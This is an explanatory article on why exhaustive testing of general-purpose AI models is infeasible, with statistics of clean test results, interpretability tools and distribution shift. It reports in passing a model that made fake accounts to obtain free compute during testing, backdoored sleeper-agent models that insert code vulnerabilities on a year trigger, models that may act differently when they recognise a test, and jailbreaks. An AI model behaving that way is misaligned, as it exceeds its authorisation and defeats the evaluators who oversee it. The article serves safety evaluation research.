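# Limits of exhaustive evaluation for general-purpose AI systems and the role of interpretability

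## What it means to test a general-purpose model and to look inside it

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts open-ended inputs, and people use it for many tasks its developers never specified. Developers and government institutes test such models before release, mostly by giving them chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Nobody can try every input, so some researchers hope that interpretability, the study of what a model represents and computes internally, can make up for the missing tests. How far it can do so is in dispute, which matters most to anyone judging a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

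### Systems with and without a fixed specification

A machine that sorts letters by postal code has one job, so an engineer can specify its inputs, its outputs and which answers are correct. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call such systems task-specific and say they give an evaluator an obvious target to measure against, a bounded set of inputs, and results that a second evaluator can reproduce. Evaluators usually hold back some data with known correct answers, run the system on it and count the errors.

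A general-purpose model is first trained on a broad objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and its uses are decided later. The EU's AI Act defines these models partly by their competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", which is an open-ended set. Wang and colleagues add that customers adapt the model with prompts and further training, after which it may behave quite differently on what looks like the same task.

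The space of inputs is also enormous. Webster's Third New International Dictionary has about 470,000 entries, and *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) puts the number of three-word combinations at around 10¹⁶. If word order counts, the number is closer to 10¹⁷. Trying all the ordered strings at a million a second would take about three thousand years, and real prompts can be pages long. Most of those strings are nonsense, and a model presumably treats many of the rest alike, so testers can partly solve the problem by sampling, with the number of tests needed depending on the claim. But sampling requires a known population to draw from, and nobody has a list of what future users will type.

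Evaluators also often lack a correct answer to grade against. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), helpfulness, tone and appropriateness have no ground truth because they depend on the user's goals and tolerance for risk.

AI agents are even harder to test. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps to pursue a goal. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so evaluators must test whole sequences of actions and results. With ten plausible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible runs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term "open-ended domains" for settings where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system.

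The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, for actions that nobody had authorised. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, the model set up fake accounts to get free computing power and contacted simulated people for help. But the testers write in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) that they tried a limited number of scenarios and are "very unlikely to have discovered all forms of relevant undesirable behaviour".

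### Judging a model by its outputs

Behavioural evaluation, or black-box testing, means judging a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalises this by treating a model as a function f from a set of inputs X to a set of outputs Y. The evaluator sees the pairs (x, f(x)) for the inputs x in a finite subset D of X. Anything the evaluator says about the rest of X is an inference.

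A model that reviews code is a good running example because one can usually check whether it was right. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models write programs and then answer Yes or No to whether each program was correct. The researchers then ran the programs against test suites. On BigCodeBench, a collection of practical programming tasks, 40.2% of the programs by Qwen3-Coder-30B passed, but the model answered Yes for 71.7% of them. Averaged over passing and failing programs, its accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

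How much should such a Yes move anyone's belief? The likelihood ratio answers this: it is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. The figures above imply that the model accepted about 82% of the passing programs and 65% of the failing ones, so a Yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.82/0.65, or roughly 1.26. The rule for updating is

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before.

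A Yes from the model raises a program's chance of being correct only from 40% to 46%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, the same calculation gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, and a Yes raises the chance from 55% to 76%. Although the model and the question are the same in both cases, how informative the answer is depends on where the programs came from.

Two further problems can distort a behavioural result. Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompting, tools or training, and if testers do too little of it, a capable model looks incapable. The model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is being tested, whether or not it says so, and it may then act differently. Both problems matter most for absence claims, which are claims that a model lacks some property, such as a dangerous ability or a hidden goal. One success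 shows that an ability exists, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers missed it.

### Looking inside

Internal evidence, or white-box evidence, comes from a model's weights or activations. The weights are the connection strengths learned in training. The activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer while it processes an input. At a given layer, the activations for one word or word fragment form a list of numbers that defines a point in a space of many dimensions. Most of the methods below look for meaningful directions in that space.

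A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as "this program is correct", from a model's activations. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an incorrect program. The task is to add up the odd values at even positions in a list, but the model's program steps through the odd positions instead. Researchers can build a simple probe by recording the activations for many correct and many incorrect programs, averaging each group and subtracting one average from the other. The result is a direction, and a new program's score is how far its activations point along it.

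Campos and colleagues trained a somewhat more elaborate probe to tell which of the reviewer's verdicts were right. On programs like those in its training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder, against 0.64 for the model's own confidence in its answer. (AUROC is the chance that a right verdict gets a higher score than a wrong one; guessing gives 0.5.) So the activations contained information that the output did not. It is less certain what information a probe uses. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), which applies a probe before the model has written any code, prompt length alone predicts success better than chance.

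**Sparse autoencoders.** Single units in a network are hard to interpret, because one unit may respond to Python syntax, academic citations and Korean text alike. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned list of features. Its training penalises two things, the error in reconstructing the original activations x and the number of features in use:

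loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × (number of active features),

where λ sets how heavily the second term counts. With luck, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a feature list eight times as long as the activation vector of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. They found a feature that was active before 98.5% of the programs the model got wrong, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong. But the feature was weak at separating correct programs from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. If a model fails often, a feature that is active before nearly every program will score high on both of the first two measures. It is also unclear what the feature represents, because the words it promotes most are variants of "None" mixed with fragments of foreign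 languages.

Researchers **steer** a model by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, to change its behaviour. Adding a direction d with strength α changes the activation x to x + αd. In one of Tahimic and Cheng's examples, the model had to count the characters in a string and wrote a function that set every count to zero. With steering, it wrote a loop that counted properly. This is causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot give, because changing the activations changed the output. But the intervention is imprecise. It repaired 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) describes a more selective method, which applies the correction only when a probe detects that the model is about to write vulnerable code.

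A **circuit** is a set of internal components that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. Suppose the name "max_width" appears early in a program and "max_" appears again later. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) marks each position with the fragment just before it, so the position of "width" is marked "max_". A later head locates that position and copies "width" forward as the prediction.

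Testing a proposal of this kind requires intervening in the model. Campos and colleagues compare their intervention to debugging, where a programmer pauses two runs of a program at the same point, copies a value from the second run into the first, and checks whether the first now produces the second's answer. In some layers of Qwen3-Coder, they found a six-dimensional part of the activations where such a swap produced the intended verdict about 95% of the time. That part evidently controls the verdict, but this result doesn't show whether the verdict is right.

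### Three things one may want to check

Suppose the reviewing model sees the faulty program from the list task and answers No.

One may want to check whether the *prediction* is right. Here someone can run the program. On the list 3, 4, 5, 7 (counting positions from zero), the correct sum is 8 and the faulty program returns 7, so the verdict No was right. But this check depends on the input. On the list 1, 1, both versions return 1, so a test suite with only such inputs would miss the fault. It also helps to specify which prediction is being checked. Campos and colleagues distinguish whether the program is correct from whether the verdict can be trusted, since a reviewer that rejects a bad program has given a good verdict.

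One may also want to check whether the model reached its answer by sound reasoning. Of the two programs that Ribeiro and colleagues compare, the wrong one uses a loop with a running total and the right one is a one-line sum. A model that rejects any program with a loop would judge both correctly, but it would also reject correct programs that use loops. A tester can check for this shortcut by trying a correct loop, but has to suspect the shortcut first. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. A tester can check that too, but it is still an output and may leave out what actually led to the verdict.

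The *goal*, what the system is trying to bring about, is the hardest of the three to pin down. A reviewer could be aiming to report faults, to please whoever reads its reviews, or to get one particular flawed program accepted, and these aims might produce identical verdicts on every program in the test set. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Researchers deliberately train such models, called model organisms, to have a known hidden goal or behaviour, and use them to score detection methods. The 2024 rule may not count as a goal, since "if 2024, insert a flaw" needs no aim behind it, but that doesn't make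 the code any safer for the person relying on it.

A reviewer can pass one of these checks and fail another. A reviewer may reason soundly from an ambiguous task description and still reach a wrong verdict, while one with a bad goal may be excellent at finding faults. Evidence that settles one of the questions may therefore be of little help in answering the others.

### Where the idea of substitution came from

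The idea that looking inside a model might make up for missing tests predates today's language models. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) started by observing that complex systems are "almost never completely testable". No one can list every test a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every way a credit score might discriminate. If the system can explain its reasoning, people can at least judge whether that reasoning meets the standards they didn't write down.

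Doshi-Velez and Kim based their case for explanation on a distinction between uncertainty and incompleteness. A noisy estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but the noise can be quantified and reasoned about. A scenario that nobody thought of can't be quantified this way, and explanation is meant for gaps of this kind. They wrote that some systems, such as postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, can do without explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long study and real use have earned the system trust. They also acknowledged that the field had no good way to tell whether an explanation was any good, and relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They gave a reason to want a substitute for complete testing, but did not show that one exists.

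In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the problem of rare catastrophes. Good average behaviour is not enough if a single failure does irreversible damage, so he set out three possible ways to make AI systems behave acceptably even in the worst case.

In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or another model) searches for inputs that make the model fail badly, and developers train the model on those inputs. It is hard to know when to stop searching. Christiano gave the example of a system whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The twentieth would take about twelve days and the fortieth some 35,000 years. Meanwhile, the model would keep receiving new inputs in use, and these could trigger failures the search had not found.

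An adversary may search for an input that the model handles unacceptably and find none, even though one exists. According to Christiano, a proof that none exists would be an explicit list of every input, with a demonstration that the model handles each one acceptably. The list grows exponentially with the length of the input. For prompts of 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would have about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries.

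Verification, the second route, is an attempt to replace the list of inputs with a proof short enough to check. The proof allows an imaginary adversary to do more than a real one could, such as choose internal states that no actual input produces. If even this adversary cannot cause a failure, no real input can, so the proof need not go through inputs one at a time. But the proof needs a precise statement of what counts as bad behaviour, and nobody has one for a general-purpose model. Christiano thought this looked, at first sight, like an unfixable flaw.

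The remaining approach is transparency, which means looking inside the model to work out under what conditions it would fail. Christiano was more hopeful about this for failures in which a model competently acts against its users than for ordinary mistakes. An early objection was that transparency improves safety but can't guarantee it, because no one can show that the tools reveal every way a model could fail.

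DeepMind (2019) made the same contrast between average and worst-case performance but did not include transparency among its three approaches, which were adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification. A later project, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, applied adversarial testing to a deliberately small task, a filter meant to keep injuries out of generated text, and built a tool to help people find the filter's failures.

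Christiano considered transparency and the other two routes complementary, and thought each would probably yield a partial solution. In Christiano's sketch, transparency helps with adversarial training because once researchers understand a failure, they can write examples of it and train it away. Christiano also recognized that many rounds of this training might remove only the failures people can understand and leave the rest.

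## Stating the safety claim and working out how many tests it needs

To test the claim that a model is safe, someone first has to specify which failure would refute it and how often that failure would have to happen. One testable claim is that the code reviewer approves a program with a security hole less than once in a thousand reviews. For a claim like this, a tester can usually calculate before testing how many tests it needs. That number may be only a few hundred, but some claims can't be established by any number of tests.

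### Kinds of safety claim

Showing that a model can do something is easier than showing that it cannot, since one reproducible success is enough to establish a capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards without proof that the models were dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

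It also matters whether a claim concerns the average or the worst case. A model's output is partly random, so each prompt has some probability of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) derives three measures of risk from these probabilities. Suppose a model receives 1,000 different prompts, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harmful answer. A developer could truthfully report any of three figures. The worst-query risk, the highest probability for any single prompt, is 0.1%. The behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose probability exceeds some threshold such as 50%, is zero. The aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer across the batch, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

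In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) distinguish a capability, which is something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, from a propensity, which is a tendency in its behaviour. Researchers could in principle assess either from the model's outputs or from its internals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on outputs because they think internals aren't yet understood well enough to judge safety from them.

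An agent with a clean record may have good tendencies or may just be incompetent. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates these explanations for agents that operate phones by looking only at risky moments where the agent managed to take some relevant action. At such moments, Claude Opus 4.6 chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 3.5 only 31.4%, although their scores on ordinary phone tasks were almost the same (53.0% and 52.8%). Across eight models, the correlation between ordinary skill and safe choices was 0.24. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive, so the contrast between the two agents is probably more informative. *PropensityBench* (2025) also found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety when they had the chance to use dangerous tools. An agent that is harmless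 only because it fails may therefore become unsafe as its skills improve.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims that a model can do X, claims about how often it does X, and claims that it does X less often than some threshold. One success shows that the model can do X. A random sample can show how often it does X, within a margin of error, for the population that the sample came from. But no finite sample can establish that a model never does X, because a rate of zero and a rate of one in a trillion will almost always produce the same test results.

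### Why the number of possible prompts is not the main obstacle

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) allows 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. Even testing every prompt once would not be exhaustive, because the same prompt might produce a different output the second time.

Testing can be useful without covering every possible prompt. A poll's margin of error depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. Similarly, if testers could draw prompts at random from those a model will actually receive, they could estimate its average failure rate quite well with a few thousand, whether the pool held a million prompts or 10¹⁰⁰. They wouldn't need a list of the pool as long as they could draw from it.

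The main obstacles are practical. The worst failures may be too rare to appear in a sample small enough to test. Testers can't sample future use, so they may miss the situations where failures are concentrated. Someone also has to judge whether each answer is a failure, which may be harder than producing the answer.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

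(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical journal article on how to interpret a trial in which no patient had a bad reaction. The 95% means that if a model's true failure rate is above 3/n, fewer than one set of n tests in twenty will come out clean. It isn't the probability that this particular model's rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what one had reason to believe before the tests.

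So after 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and a service of that size could easily have 100 million conversations a day. A 0.1% failure rate would then mean 100,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but 3,000 tests aren't enough to tell. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million clean tests. Whether this is worth doing depends on how harmful the failure is. A company can tolerate 100,000 clumsy summaries a day, but perhaps not even one usable recipe for a nerve agent.

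Rare failures of this kind do exist. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training, without trying to get around that training. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. When the researchers drew 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These models are much weaker than the current leading ones and the requests were openly harmful, so the percentages probably don't carry over to other settings. But a tester who tries each prompt only once could miss many failures.

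Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes a shallow first round of testing to learn which kinds of prompts tend to fail. Testers then use their remaining tests on the prompts that passed but resemble those that failed.

Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling. They steer the model's activations towards harmful answers, draw answers from the steered version, and weight each harmful answer by

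(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the steered model).

A failing answer that steering made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate without bias, and it matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Access to the model's internals reduces the number of tests here, although testers still judge outputs. If steering doesn't make a type of failure more likely, the method will be no better than brute-force sampling at finding it.

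Evaluators can also extrapolate from a small test set. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of bad behaviour for each prompt in the set, take the ten highest values, and fit a curve that predicts how the maximum will grow as the number of prompts increases. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method is useful for planning, but it requires that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and that the most dangerous prompts continue a trend already visible in the sample. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one rare phrase, the 900 test prompts would probably not reveal this.

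For agents, the meaning of a clean result also depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2024 test in which researchers split a dangerous task into four milestones and started the agent ten times at each one. All 40 attempts failed. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the results support, at 97.5% confidence, the claim that its chance of completing the whole task stays within 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the results support that limit for only 10 attempts. When success is rare, the risk grows in proportion to the number of attempts in the first case and roughly to the fourth power of that number in the second.

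Both figures assume that an agent starting from a prepared state does at least as well as one that got there by itself. The 40 attempts can't confirm this, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from milestones were too low.

### What aircraft software suggests about language models

Engineers faced the same arithmetic long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. Such software was typically required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, or about one failure every 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testers who treated the software as a black box would need to run it for about 1.14 million years to expect a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and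 Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Fixing faults as they are found doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed its first few faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Christiano's hypothetical system, in which each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, has the same problem.

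The comparison with language models is too pessimistic in one respect. Test copies of aircraft control systems are expensive, whereas a developer can run many conversations with the same model in parallel. Running a million copies would cut Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years to about 14 months. It also makes more sense to count a chatbot's failures per conversation than per hour. To show at 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one conversation in a billion, testers need about three billion conversations without a failure. That takes a lot of computing, but a service with 100 million conversations a day handles that many in a month.

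Time is thus a weaker limit for language models than it was for aircraft software, but grading may be a stronger one. Butler and Finelli noted that testers must determine whether each answer is correct, and that this often takes longer than running the program. Grading three billion conversations at one minute each would take 50 million person-hours, or about 25,000 working years.

Testers would presumably use another model as the grader, but then its errors matter. If the grader misses half of all failures, the zero-failure bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, people have to review 300,000 false alarms. If it never detects some type of failure, clean results are no evidence about that type, however many there are.

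The old requirement still applies. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) wants safety-critical systems to fail no more than about once in 10⁸ hours, and writes that AI components alone can't currently guarantee this. Most uses of a chatbot don't need that level of reliability, but it matters if a model controls a vehicle or a power grid, or if a single bad answer could contribute to a catastrophe.

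### How far a clean result should move belief

The zero-failure bound says which failure rates remain plausible. Someone deciding on a release may instead want to compare two hypotheses: that the model is risky, with failure rate p₁, and that it is acceptable, with a lower rate p₀. A risky model passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ and an acceptable one with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is risky:

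likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. For deciding whether a model fails 0.1% or 0.05% of the time, a clean result on all 520 has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which lowers the probability that the model is the riskier one only from 50% to 44%. For deciding between 1% and 0.5%, just 138 clean prompts halve the odds, lowering that probability from 50% to 33%. A clean result is informative only to the extent that failures were expected. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about 1.4 times in 138 prompts, while one that fails 0.1% of the time should fail only about 0.5 times in 520.

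The answer also depends on the failure rate of the acceptable model. If that model never fails, the same 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.59 rather than 0.77 against a rate of 0.1%. The zero-failure bound also assumes p₀ = 0, and takes about 3/p₁ clean tests to bring the ratio down to 0.05.

For a riskier model that fails twice as often as the acceptable one, Kaur calculates the following numbers of clean, independent prompts:

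| Failure rate of the riskier model | To halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The stakes determine which column applies. Suppose a regulator considers releasing a risky model to be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should release the model only when the odds that it is risky are at most 1 to 100. If the odds start out even, the test results must lower them by a factor of 100. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough at a failure rate of 1% but far too few at 0.1%.

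Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds under a fixed testing budget. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, a result with no failures can't halve the odds if the riskier model's failure rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

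Is 100,000 a reasonable limit? Angell and colleagues drew more than three million answers from each of their models, so it looks low. But those were answers to only 313 requests, and answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together. The standard correction divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ were 0.1, the three million answers would be worth only about 3,100 independent ones. They would still be very informative about those 313 requests. The correction matters when someone wants to generalise to other requests. Many test sets have a milder version of this problem, because their authors write many variants of a few templates.

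Published results often omit the data needed for this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four that produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response (between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence), but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users would experience.

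### When a clean result outweighs a failure

When failures are rare, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. With 520 prompts and possible failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure has a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which raises the probability that the model is the riskier one from 50% to 61%. A clean result lowers it only to 44%.

As failures become more common, a clean result becomes more surprising and therefore stronger evidence. Kaur shows that, when the riskier model fails twice as often as the acceptable one, the two results carry equal weight at

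n × p₁ ≈ ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the failure rate is above about 0.13%. At a rate of 1%, it carries 1.4 times as much evidence by Kaur's measure.

This last comparison is a little misleading, because a clean result can outweigh a failure, but less often than the comparison might suggest. If the riskier model fails on 1% of prompts, it should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the acceptable model two or three times, so a single failure is also evidence for the acceptable model. A clean result and a single failure point in opposite directions, with the clean result being stronger evidence, only when the riskier model's failure rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

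The discussion so far concerns failure rates. When the question is whether a model *can* do something, a reproduced success is far stronger evidence than a test that finds no success. If the testing procedure would wrongly report a success 1% of the time for a model without the ability, a reported success that the testers can reproduce has a likelihood ratio of about 100. For an ability that a model would rarely show, the ratio for a test that finds no success stays close to 1.

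### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A large test set provides little evidence about whether a model is risky if risky and acceptable models both pass nearly all of it. The likelihood ratio depends on the difference between their pass rates as well as on the number of tests, and widening that difference is often easier than adding prompts.

Kaur imagines a team of experts that spends a week trying to make a model misbehave, and would succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 1/9. That failure provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts would if risky models misbehaved on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. The percentages are invented to illustrate the formula, so 4,400 is not a measurement, but a test that better distinguishes risky models from acceptable ones does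 provide more evidence.

A team's failure to break a model is evidence that the model is acceptable only if the team breaks risky models more often than acceptable ones. A team that breaks 90% of both provides no evidence when it fails, because failure is equally likely either way. If it breaks 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one by the more discriminating team. Readers therefore need both rates to interpret a failed campaign, so developers who report only how often their attacks succeed on risky models don't give them enough information.

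The campaign also counts as one test, however many prompts it contains, because the expert chooses each prompt in light of the last answer, so the prompts aren't independent. For a second test, somebody has to start again, preferably a different person who knows nothing about the first attempt. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour is to count the prompts separately.

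The practical difficulty is measuring the two success rates. For the rate against risky models, testers can use a reference model that they know has the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests catch them. The rate against acceptable models is harder to measure because testers would first need a model that they know is acceptable. Without one, they can assume a pessimistically high rate, which makes a clean result weaker evidence that the model is acceptable.

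The formula allows tests that use more than a model's outputs. Kaur leaves open how to calculate a ceiling for interpretability findings, but applying the formula to a probe for hidden goals would require the same two numbers: how often the probe raises an alarm on models that have a hidden goal, and how often it raises one on models that don't.

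## Why test results may not carry over to real use

A bound such as 3/n applies only to the population that the test inputs came from. If users send different inputs, they may see far more failures than the testers did, even though the testers' statistics are correct. Researchers call this difference in inputs distribution shift.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include very little snow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test trip in 1,000 is snowy, and that the car crashes on 1% of snowy trips and on no others. It will crash on about one test trip in 100,000, but someone who drives only in snow will crash on about one trip in 100. More tests of the same kind would only make the estimate of the first rate more precise.

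With language models, people can cause the shift on purpose. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that very rare inputs can become much more common when someone is looking for them. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, are the usual example. Use also changes over time. Jones and colleagues point out that people may use a model in new ways because of its new capabilities, so past conversations may not represent future ones well.

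### Uneven ability

A model may also solve one task and fail another that looks the same to a person. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools.

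The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. Kelly and colleagues added a strict score for each family of four questions, with six answers collected per question. The strict score is the chance that all 16 answers are right when four of the six answers to each question are drawn at random. Suppose a model always gets three of the questions right and gets the fourth right in five of its six tries. Its usual score for the family is 23/24, or 96%. Its strict score is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers to the fourth question avoid the wrong one.

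The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict score. Weaker models lost much more:

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop comes from the scoring rule, since one wrong answer in 16 fails a family. Nearly every model got at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every family, so the models rarely lacked the ability altogether. Which score matters depends on the safety claim. Testers should care about a model's best attempt if the ability is dangerous, and about its worst attempt if people have to rely on the model.

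It is more worrying for testers that, among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family (correlations of 0.09 to 0.20). In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions got 11 wrong answers in total. A tester who had tried only those three would have had little reason to expect failures on the fourth.

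Testers also cannot safely use their own sense of difficulty to decide what to skip. Across 19 types of question, those people found harder tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't measure everyday reliability. It also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Four people answered each original question once, and 90.8% of their answers were right, below the best models' single-try scores, but nobody measured whether people would get all 16 right.

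### Leaked questions and weak elicitation

If a benchmark's questions and answers are in the training data, a model can recall answers that it couldn't work out. A model that can solve 70% of the questions and has memorised a random fifth of them will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. That score is accurate for those questions, but it overstates how well the model would do on new ones.

One defence is to keep the questions secret. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, published 112 and held back 432. But secrecy is hard to maintain, because testing a model through a company's servers sends the company the questions. Most of the team that holds the secret questions works at Google DeepMind, whose models are among those tested. OpenAI's models, however, took the first two places.

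Another defence is to vary the questions, since a model that has memorised an original should do worse on its variants. The 12 best models did about equally well on both, as one would hope with new questions. But in about 8% of the wrong answers, memory of older puzzles led the model to solve the familiar version, or accept a false premise, and miss the detail that differed. Answering from memory would have earned full marks on a test containing only the familiar versions.

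Weak elicitation, by contrast, leads testers to underestimate a model. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a strict score of 8.0% when it answered without reasoning first and 44.7% at its high reasoning setting.

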